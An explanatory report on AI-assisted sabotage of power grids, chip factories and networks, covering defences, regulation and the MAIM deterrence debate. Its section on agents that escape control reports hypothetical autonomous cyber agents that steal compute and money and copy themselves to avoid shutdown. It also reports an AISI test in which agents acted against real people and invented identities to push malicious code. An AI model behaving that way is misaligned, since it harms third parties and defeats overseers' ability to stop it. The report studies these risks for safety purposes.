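Suppose ten groups each attack a utility twice a year, with a 1% chance of success and $500 million of damage when they succeed. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI doubled all four quantities, the harm would rise 16-fold to $1.6 billion. Errors multiply in the same way, so if every estimate were twice as high as it should be, the result would be 16 times too high.

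An attack succeeds only if every step works, so the chances of completing each step have to be multiplied together. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the four steps needed to reach the controls, and then a 5% chance of breaking the equipment. The overall chance of success is about 0.3%. If AI raises the chance of completing each of the first four steps to 90%, the overall chance becomes about 3.3%, more than ten times as high. But even if those four steps were certain to work, the overall chance would be only 5% unless AI also helped with breaking the equipment.

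An attacker could make up for a low success rate by trying more often. Twenty independent attempts with a 3.3% chance each would give an almost even chance of at least one success. Attempts on the same utility wouldn't be independent, though, since its staff would probably strengthen their defences after discovering the first few.

The numbers in these examples are invented, and those in the actual models are not much more reliable. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion between them. For the others, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

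The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. They also disagreed more when they had to imagine AI that could solve harder exercises. The simulated experts were more confident and usually predicted smaller increases in the number of attacks and the damage. Their confidence isn't evidence that they were right, because there is no record of AI-assisted sabotage to check their estimates against.

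In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected harm. The increase was larger if AI could solve every exercise in the two sets of hacking tests that the researchers used. Sperisen and colleagues think AI may be close to solving all exercises of this general type, so the higher estimates may now be more relevant. But both sets test attacks on ordinary software, so a perfect score would be little evidence of whether an AI system could break a turbine.

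Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The models are more useful for finding which assumption two experts disagree about. The models also measure economic damage, which is a poor guide to how long an attack would delay AI development. A blackout could cost a city's businesses a lot of money while a data centre outside the city kept running on its own generators.

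### Agents that escape control

In most of these scenarios, a person decides what to attack. Some researchers worry that AI agents could escape their operators' control and attack targets that nobody chose. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argued that AI safety researchers had mostly described this danger vaguely, and that both they and military ethicists had underestimated it.

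*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, gives a more concrete account. Governments and criminals have reasons to want agents that can work for weeks without instructions, since sending instructions takes time and can reveal who is operating the agent. Such an agent might pursue its goal in ways its operators never intended. Because it could break into computers, it could also steal processing power and money to keep itself running. If it copied itself, turning off the original would not stop the copies.

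Ee and colleagues consider such an escape unlikely with the first agents of this kind, because an escaped agent would have to stay focused on its own goals and find computers to run on while people tried to shut it down. They guessed that agents capable of long, sophisticated campaigns might be feasible between 2028 and 2030. They based that guess on trends in which AI's abilities doubled every seven or eight months, so AISI's more recent figures would point to an earlier date.

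AISI's *Incident Report* provides evidence that agents can go beyond their instructions. In a hacking test in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. Another agent left messages inviting others to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

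AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions made it look as if the task could only be done by breaking the rules. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of lasting harm. The agents didn't try to break out of the test system or resist being shut down, so the incident supports the claim that agents may exceed their instructions, but not that people would be unable to stop them.

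An escaped agent would itself need electricity, networks and chips, which gives it a reason not to damage them. It might still do so by accident, just as Stuxnet and NotPetya spread further than their makers needed. People trying to stop it could cause a longer interruption than the agent itself. Companies might shut down their data centres to search for copies, and governments might try some of the drastic measures Vermeer examined, though he doubted they would work.

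## How are chip factories, networks and grids defended?

AI lets attackers make more attempts, so even careful defenders should expect some to succeed. Chipmakers, network operators and power companies therefore try not only to keep malware out but also to stop it from spreading, work without the affected computers and recover quickly. Some of their measures have worked in real attacks, while others are recommendations or new rules that no serious attack has tested.

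### Keeping malware out

TSMC's 2018 outbreak began when staff connected a machine that had arrived infected. In early 2022, the trade association SEMI published two standards that address this problem. E187 covers the design of fab equipment, including its operating system, network security, malware protection and monitoring. E188 covers the delivery, installation, repair and upgrading of a machine, including control over removable media that engineers plug into it. E188 applies more directly to the TSMC case, because even a well-designed machine can pick up malware on its way into the factory.

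TSMC led the work on E187, according to SEMI, while engineers from Intel and the software company Cimetrix led E188. In October 2024, SEMI added E191, which defines how each computer in a machine reports its operating system and version to the factory. This helps the factory find computers that need an update.

All these standards are voluntary, so they matter mainly if chipmakers refuse to buy equipment that doesn't comply. TSMC is big enough to do that, and in 2022 it began working with SEMI on a guide for its suppliers. Padmanabhan's *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance* describes later guidance on E187's 12 core requirements. Consilien's *SEMI E187 Compliance*, a guide from a company with services to sell, reports that SEMI Taiwan launched a certification programme in 2025.

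No public study measures whether the standards have reduced infections. TSMC hasn't reported another outbreak like the one in 2018, but such outbreaks were rare before the standards too. The standards do little for machines that a fab already owns. Chipmakers use some machines for decades, and suppliers may stop updating the software long before the machines wear out. Replacing a working machine only to improve security would be very expensive, so fabs usually add protection around it instead.

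NIST, the US standards agency, is working with a SEMI consortium on a broader guide, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing*. It applies NIST's general framework, which runs from identifying risks to recovering from an attack, to the particular goals of a chip factory. This guide too will be voluntary. Companies can use it to decide what to protect first, but they choose the specific measures themselves. *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025), the first draft, came out in February 2025 and was open for public comment until July. In June 2026 NIST still described the profile as in development.

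Power companies in North America must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which NERC writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves for the United States. The standards include rules on access to control systems, network separation, suppliers and recovery plans, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. The strictest rules apply to the control centres, power stations and substations whose failure would do the most harm.

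Smaller sites have lighter rules because losing one hardly affects the grid. But hackers might attack many at once, as they did in Poland in December 2025. FERC has approved a standard, CIP-003-11, to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack on these "low-impact" facilities. The approval took effect on 26 May 2026.

The CIP standards mostly don't cover the local networks that deliver electricity to homes and businesses. Individual states regulate those. It's hard to say how well the standards work, because no public report describes hackers causing a blackout in North America either before or after the standards took effect.

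### Stopping it from spreading

The standard advice is to keep the office network separate from operational technology and to control every connection between them. Some plants use a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction, so managers can see readings from the machines but nobody can send commands back. Separation is meant to protect the machines when hackers already have access to the office network, as in the Volt Typhoon case.

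Separating control systems from the internet slows intruders but doesn't always stop them. Stuxnet reached the control systems at Natanz even though they had no internet connection. Separation is also inconvenient, because engineers want production data at their desks and suppliers want to maintain machines remotely. Each exception made for them adds a connection that somebody has to guard.

Keeping factory machines on a separate network can shorten a shutdown even if the malware would never have reached them. Colonial Pipeline and LG Energy Solution both shut down equipment that still worked because managers didn't know how far an attack had spread. A company has less reason to halt its factories if it can show that their network is separate and free of malware.

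To detect intruders, a company has to watch the traffic inside its networks as well as at the border. The hackers in Littleton's utility went unnoticed for months. NERC's CIP-015 standard requires monitoring inside the grid's more important control networks, and NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) list a revised version for adoption. Small utilities may struggle to pay for the skilled staff needed to interpret the alarms.

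False routes, like malware, can spread across the internet. In 2008 Pakistan's government ordered telecoms companies to block YouTube, and one of them accidentally told networks worldwide that it was the route to the site. Much of the internet couldn't reach YouTube for about two hours.

Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is meant to stop networks from announcing internet addresses they aren't authorized to announce. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a digitally signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks compare each announcement with these records and can reject one that doesn't match. Since 2024, more than half of the routes in the global routing table have had such a record, though the records only help if other networks check them.

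The evidence that RPKI works is fairly good. In 2022 the network monitoring company Kentik found that routes that failed the check typically reached only a third to a half as many networks as they otherwise would. But basic RPKI confirms only which network a route should lead to, so it can miss a false claim about the path in between. It also couldn't have helped Facebook in 2021, because Facebook withdrew its own routes. RPKI records need protection too. In January 2024 an intruder changed Orange Spain's records, which led other networks to reject the company's real routes and left many of its customers offline for about three hours.

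### Working without the affected computers

A website can avoid depending on one DNS company by using two. In October 2016, hijacked household devices flooded the DNS company Dyn with traffic, and many people lost access to sites such as Twitter on and off for most of a day. Sites with a second provider had some protection. Four years later, Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal found that 89% of the 100,000 most popular websites still critically depended on an outside company for DNS, content delivery or security certificates.

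A second provider is less useful if it relies on the same cable or software as the first. A spare DNS provider also costs much less than a spare cluster of AI chips.

Manual operation is the best-tested fallback for power companies, and it ended the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. It has also worked in heavy industry. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, staff kept the smelters running with more manual work while the company restored its computers from backups. Hydro didn't pay the ransom, but the attack cost it at least 550 million kroner, or more than $60 million.

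Operators lose the ability to work manually if they don't practise it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on preparing for accidents and attacks that involve AI, recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual or older ways of working in case they can no longer trust their AI systems. Jackson accepts that these alternatives are less efficient and cost money to maintain. Manual work would be little help in a fab, which can't make much without its software.

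The grid also has to cope when data centres switch to their own backup power all at once, as they did in Northern Virginia. NERC asked power companies how they dealt with large new customers and found that they generally lacked sufficient procedures. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, therefore set out "Essential Actions" for them. The actions weren't mandatory, but companies had to report their progress by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

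Binding rules are on the way. On 16 July, six days before the largest of the Virginia disconnections, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file its first standards for these customers by the end of the year and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC set firm deadlines because it wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable gave.

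The draft standards in NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) cover how data centres connect to the grid, what information they share with grid operators and how their protective equipment works with the grid's. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts on lines of 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

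These rules are meant to protect the grid from data centres, and they won't keep malware out of either. But if data centres stay connected through a brief disturbance, a fault or an attack is less likely to grow into a blackout.

### Recovering quickly

The smaller Polish heating plant recovered within hours because its staff had backups of the programs for its controllers. This is direct evidence that keeping backups, which costs little, can speed recovery. The backups have to be stored where the malware can't reach them, and staff need to have practised using them.

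NotPetya wiped all but one of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that held its directory of users and permissions. These servers backed one another up, but they were all on the same network. The one that survived, in Ghana, did so by luck, because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Maersk rebuilt the directory from it.

Virtualisation can make rebuilding easier. It lets one physical computer run several simulated ones, and staff can replace an infected simulated computer with a clean copy without touching the hardware. The older CIP standards assumed that each system ran on its own machine. FERC (2026) approved 11 updated standards that let power companies use virtualisation, and expects this to help them respond more flexibly to attacks. Many companies would have to replace old equipment first.

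Some utilities share spare transformers, because a broken one can't be restored from a backup. American power companies set up a sharing scheme in 2006. In a 2012 test, the US government and its partners moved three specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. Replacing dozens after a disaster would be much harder than moving three in a planned test, and a spare has to match the voltage and design of the one it replaces.

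In April 2013 gunfire disabled 17 transformers at a substation in California. The utility sent power by other routes and avoided a major blackout, although the repairs took almost a month. The same precautions would help if malware ever broke transformers.

### What the law requires

One company's precautions may be wasted if a careless supplier or customer lets the malware in. Jackson cites research from after the 11 September 2001 attacks, which found that this risk can discourage firms from investing in protection at all. Laws can help by making every company meet a minimum standard.

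The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers energy companies, data centres, cloud and DNS providers, internet exchange points and manufacturers of electronics. These organisations must manage the risk from suppliers, keep backups and plan for recovery. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and give a fuller account within 72 hours. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but many were late, and the European Commission formally warned 19 of them in May 2025.

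Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 but set no minimum security requirements for them. The UK government's policy paper *Data centres* explains how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this. The bill would cover sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. A large AI training site would be far above either threshold. Operators would have to manage risks, limit the effects of incidents and report significant ones to the communications regulator, Ofcom. They would also have to report near misses, which could warn other operators before an attack succeeds.

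The government's main example of the danger is from July 2022, when two data centres serving a hospital trust failed in a heatwave and three hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems. The law therefore treats resilience as more than keeping hackers out.

The bill has grown as it has moved through Parliament. Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government proposed a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an October amendment to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords was due to consider the bill again on 7 December. Even after the bill becomes law, its data centre rules will need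 secondary legislation to take effect.

Singapore passed its own law first. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, and that the regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

| Standard or law | Who it covers | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI E187 and E188 | Makers and installers of fab equipment | Only if a customer insists | Published in early 2022 |
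| NIST semiconductor profile | Chipmakers | No | Draft, February 2025 |
| CIP-003-11 | Smaller sites on the North American high-voltage grid | Yes | Approved, with effect from May 2026 |
| NERC's data centre load standards | Computing loads of 50 megawatts or more | Not yet | With FERC since November 2026 |
| NIS2 | Energy, digital infrastructure, electronics and other sectors in the EU | Yes, through national laws | Deadline passed in October 2024 |
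| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centres of 1 or 10 megawatts and above, among others | Not yet | In Parliament in late November 2026 |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Major data centres | Yes, once in force | Passed in October 2026 |

Most of these rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work. They can require a company to have a recovery plan, but inspectors may not find out that the plan is bad until the company has to use it.

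### Giving defenders strong AI first

AI developers can also help defenders by letting them use a powerful model before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Because the model was so good at hacking, the company gave only selected organisations access, and they used it to look for flaws in their own software.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside assessment by Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This raises significant doubt about Project Glasswing, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Skill at exploitation still helps defenders tell which known flaws are dangerous.

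The defenders' head start was fairly short. On 9 June, about two months after the programme began, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, so attackers didn't immediately get everything the defenders had. Open-weight models, which are only months behind the best ones, have no reliable safeguards.

A software company can often publish a fix within that time, but a power station or chip factory may wait for planned maintenance to install it. Suppose a fix takes two months to write and each plant has one maintenance period a year, with the plants' dates spread evenly across the year. Six months after the head start began, only about a third of the plants would have installed the fix. Project Glasswing therefore probably helps cloud companies and AI developers more than it helps operators of industrial equipment.

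### Protection against theft and protection against sabotage

AI companies have thought a lot about how to stop rivals from stealing their models. The best-known guide is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The report describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states.

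A company could protect its model weights well against theft and still be easy to disrupt. Encryption prevents a thief from reading stolen weights, but malware can erase an encrypted file as easily as any other. Limiting how fast data can leave the building makes a huge model hard to copy, but doesn't stop a command that turns off the cooling. A plan to protect the weights may also ignore the power supply and the chip factories, because nobody can steal the model from there.

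Protecting model weights from theft can conflict with protecting them from destruction. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely guarded systems, since each extra copy could be stolen. Protecting against wipers calls for more copies in more places. A company can manage both risks by storing an encrypted backup offline at a second secure site, but it is unlikely to do so if it plans only for theft.

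Many precautions make both theft and sabotage harder, including strict limits on who can change important systems, checks on staff and monitoring for intruders.

### Preparing for a crisis

After a large attack, governments would have to decide how to respond before they knew much about it. RAND explored this in an exercise where participants played the US president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise.

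The participants wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI agent or someone else. They therefore thought it very important to work out quickly who was responsible. The disputes over Poland and Caracas suggest this would be difficult.

Many participants in the exercise thought the United States couldn't currently deal with such an attack, and that an effective response might be almost impossible if an escaped AI was behind it. They were pessimistic partly because the agents in the scenario had already spread very widely. The participants prioritized faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before a crisis. An exercise like this can reveal which decisions would be hard, but not whether the recommended measures would work.

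Jackson argues that resilience can also help a country compete, though countries usually treat AI as a race to build the most advanced system. The winner of that race would collect the benefits over many years, but would also suffer harm from accidents and misuse. A slower country that limited that harm might eventually do better.

In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up's costs are only 5% lower than the winner's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and costs the winner 96, so the winner gains 4 a year. The runner-up's costs are 91.2, so it gains 8.8. Even if it starts five years later, its total gains match the winner's in a little over four years. But this result depends on the costs being nearly as large as the benefits. If AI cost the winner only 20 a year, a runner-up with the same 5% advantage would need 400 years to catch up.

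Jackson's proposals mainly address AI accidents and misuse, but several would also help against sabotage. One is for data centres to develop ways to isolate a single customer's harmful AI system. At present, operators can't easily distinguish one customer's activity from everyone else's, so they may have to choose between letting a harmful system run and shutting down the whole building, which would cut off all their other customers.

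## Would sabotage be stabilising, lawful or defensible?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that the United States and China would be safer if each could sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Most defences instead assume that AI projects should be as hard to sabotage as possible.

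### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state tried to build a superintelligence, other powers would act out of fear before it finished. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to do so, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI.

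They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. A developer only months ahead might then leave everyone else far behind.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they think sabotage would be comparatively easy. They point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They add that most AI companies have lax security, and that states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Malware has never stopped chip production for anywhere near that long, though a blockade or a war might.

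A state might first sabotage a rival's AI project secretly, then launch open cyberattacks, then strike data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. To keep this escalation from ending in war, supporters of MAIM want states to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, allow inspections and build large data centres far from cities. They also want states to avoid hardening their projects so much that they appear to be preparing for a race.

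The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which any attacker expects devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, however, a state would strike before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such a strike to the US campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

The threat of sabotage is meant to stop both sides from racing to AGI when each has an incentive to race. To illustrate that incentive, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each side 3 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3.

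We can add sabotage to their example. If it succeeds against a lone racer with probability q and leaves the racer with 1 point instead of 4, racing brings 4 − 3q points on average. That is less than the 3 points for holding back if q is above one third, so even unreliable sabotage would be enough to deter racing. But if winning the race were worth 10 points, racing would bring 10 − 9q, and sabotage would have to succeed more than about 78% of the time. A larger prize makes racing harder to deter, and supporters of MAIM describe the prize as world domination.

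### Would a rival really attack?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, and think it could stay close by stealing American models. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and that states can't stake their security on the hope that it won't.

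Even a frightened government might hold back from an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In the early 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the country risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

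Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommended that US agencies begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures such as bombing China's AI data centres. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news story whose title means "crazy proposal", covered his recommendation under the stronger headline that the United States should bomb the data centres. Two weeks earlier, CNAS (2026) had argued that human-level AI would not automatically make a country geopolitically dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and power. If that is right, there may be less reason to strike early.

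### Seeing the danger and drawing the line

A state can't stop a dangerous project that it hasn't noticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways to misjudge a rival's AI project. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than they expected.

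Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but blame the race rather than MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds this last argument circular. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, points out that a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would have to make the threat first to get the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as a rival's ordinary industry, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

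The critics also think nobody can say exactly which development should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because a developer can approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to fight over. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines anyway. For example, US generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American grid.

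That example is weaker than it looks. Hackers may have spared the grid because a long blackout is hard to cause, or because governments are saving their access for a war, as US agencies believe China is. The salami problem also seems to exist already. Rendall and colleagues say that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, and that the early stages of feedback between AI and AI research are arguably visible. If automation keeps increasing in small steps, there may be no clear moment to attack.

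### Would the threat be strong enough?

The think tank RAND published one of the first critiques of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). One of its objections is that a state would lose its AI programme whether it obeyed the threat of sabotage or rivals carried the threat out, so it risks little by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a state races regardless, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

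MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the project. It doubts that sabotage can stop a rival from building superintelligence, and points to the limited damage Stuxnet did. AI hardware is more varied than the equipment Stuxnet attacked and belongs to many organisations, so someone would probably notice an attack and switch off the power before it spread everywhere. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down. To do more, a state would have to threaten punishment, which is more dangerous.

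Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that bombing doesn't solve the problem either, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The evidence on malware favours the critics. Known attacks have halted operations for days or weeks, and even the modelled strikes on AI hardware only delayed superintelligence. A few months' delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate.

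Secret sabotage is also a weak warning because the victim might not realise that anyone had attacked. Wildeford and Delaney object that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja think this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage deters a state whoever carries it out. But the lowest step on their ladder is supposed to communicate displeasure, which requires the victim to recognise the attack. Managers at the Polish heating plant first blamed a contractor. A government that mistook sabotage for a software bug would fix the bug and continue.

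### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney fear that a cyberattack on an AI project could lead to nuclear war. They cite the US nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A rival may not believe a threat of sabotage that could end in nuclear war. If it does, the two sides may watch each other so nervously that a mistake starts a war. Mazarr quotes the earlier RAND critique's warning that this could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

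Fear of an attack can also lead to one. The AI Frontiers essay imagines each side reasoning that the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, so it should attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such pressures exist but say any race to superintelligence creates them. They think agreed steps and regular talks would make an attack less likely to come as a surprise.

Fear of a rival's AI would probably exist without MAIM, but threats of sabotage wouldn't necessarily reduce it. The outcome depends on whether a government would treat the first cyberattack as a limited warning, as the theory requires, or as the start of a larger attack. States have little experience of sabotage as a warning, because those that sabotage each other usually deny it.

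*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. If that deterred China from sabotage, it would undermine MAIM, which requires each side to believe that the other might sabotage its AI projects.

### Hardening, hiding and nationalising

A threatened state can also protect its projects instead of giving them up. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the US would promise massive retaliation, harden its AI sites and make it hard for rivals to see how far American AI has advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

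Attacks on nuclear programmes have led states to hide them or protect them better. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined weapons programme. After an explosion damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain.

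Attacks on AI projects could have similar results. A government might decide that private companies couldn't protect themselves and take over the leading project, or merge several into one. It would probably add guards, restrict what staff could publish and let fewer outsiders test the models. These changes would make the project harder to sabotage but also harder to monitor, and rivals would have more reason to assume it was military. A state project already has support in the US, where a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI in 2024.

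*Against racing to AGI* warns that if states hardened their projects against sabotage, only the threat of missiles might remain, which would be much less stable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening for this reason. But hardening also keeps out criminals, spies and terrorists, so a government that followed this advice would have to leave its companies exposed to them as well.

RAND researchers have proposed making resilience the goal. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both disperse and protect them so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will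 emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side wins outright. If he is wrong, a rival might break the promise when it mattered most.

### Harm to everyone else

The wiper NotPetya is the clearest example of the danger of malware that spreads. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 through a popular accounting program. Within hours it had reached dozens of countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft.

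A White House estimate put the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. Maersk lost up to $300 million, and FedEx about $400 million, mainly at its European subsidiary TNT. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers and had to borrow doses of a vaccine from a US government stockpile. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost important computer systems for about a week, including some for surgery and cardiology. None of these companies had anything to do with the conflict in Ukraine, and there is no sign that NotPetya slowed AI.

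Malware that succeeded in cutting off electricity, networks or chips would do a different kind of harm. Hospitals have generators, but patients who use ventilators or oxygen machines at home may not. A blackout can soon affect the water supply, because pumps and treatment plants need electricity. When the Texas grid failed in freezing weather in February 2021, more than ten million people had to boil their tap water. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from hypothermia.

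People also depend on networks in emergencies. In July 2022 a mistake during an upgrade disconnected more than 12 million customers of the Canadian company Rogers for about a day. Some couldn't call an ambulance, and card payments failed across the country. A chip shortage causes harm more slowly. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the 2021 shortage cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue, although most of the missing chips were cheap and simple.

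### What the law forbids

Most countries make it a crime for private attackers to damage someone else's computer without permission, whatever the motive. In the United States, a person who intentionally damages computers with malware can face ten years in prison for a first offence, or life if they knowingly or recklessly cause a death. Britain also allows a life sentence for the most dangerous attacks. A defendant could plead necessity, but courts usually expect an immediate danger and no lawful way to avoid it. A defence based on a forecast about superintelligence would probably fail both tests.

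In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a set of voluntary norms at the United Nations. Under one of them, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that break international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Five months after the agreement, hackers whom the United States has identified as Russian military officers caused the first Ukrainian blackout.

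The UN Charter legally bars states from using or threatening force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. International lawyers usually judge a cyberattack by its effects, so malware that destroys machinery may count as force. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement among its experts about whether it amounted to an armed attack. Sabotage that only interrupts a training run would probably not count as force. It might still violate the other state's sovereignty, although Britain and some other governments dispute how that rule applies to computers.

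The legal case for MAIM is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state's pursuit of dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening sabotage in response is self-defence. Under the usual reading of the UN Charter, training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but not against a capability that a rival might misuse later. Israel cited that kind of future threat to justify bombing Osirak, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that norms will change as governments understand the danger, but that is a prediction about future law.

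The threat could be unlawful even if nobody carried it out. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a particular use of force would be illegal, so is a declared readiness to use it. That reasoning would apply more clearly to the upper steps of MAIM's escalation ladder, such as missile strikes, than to the lower ones.

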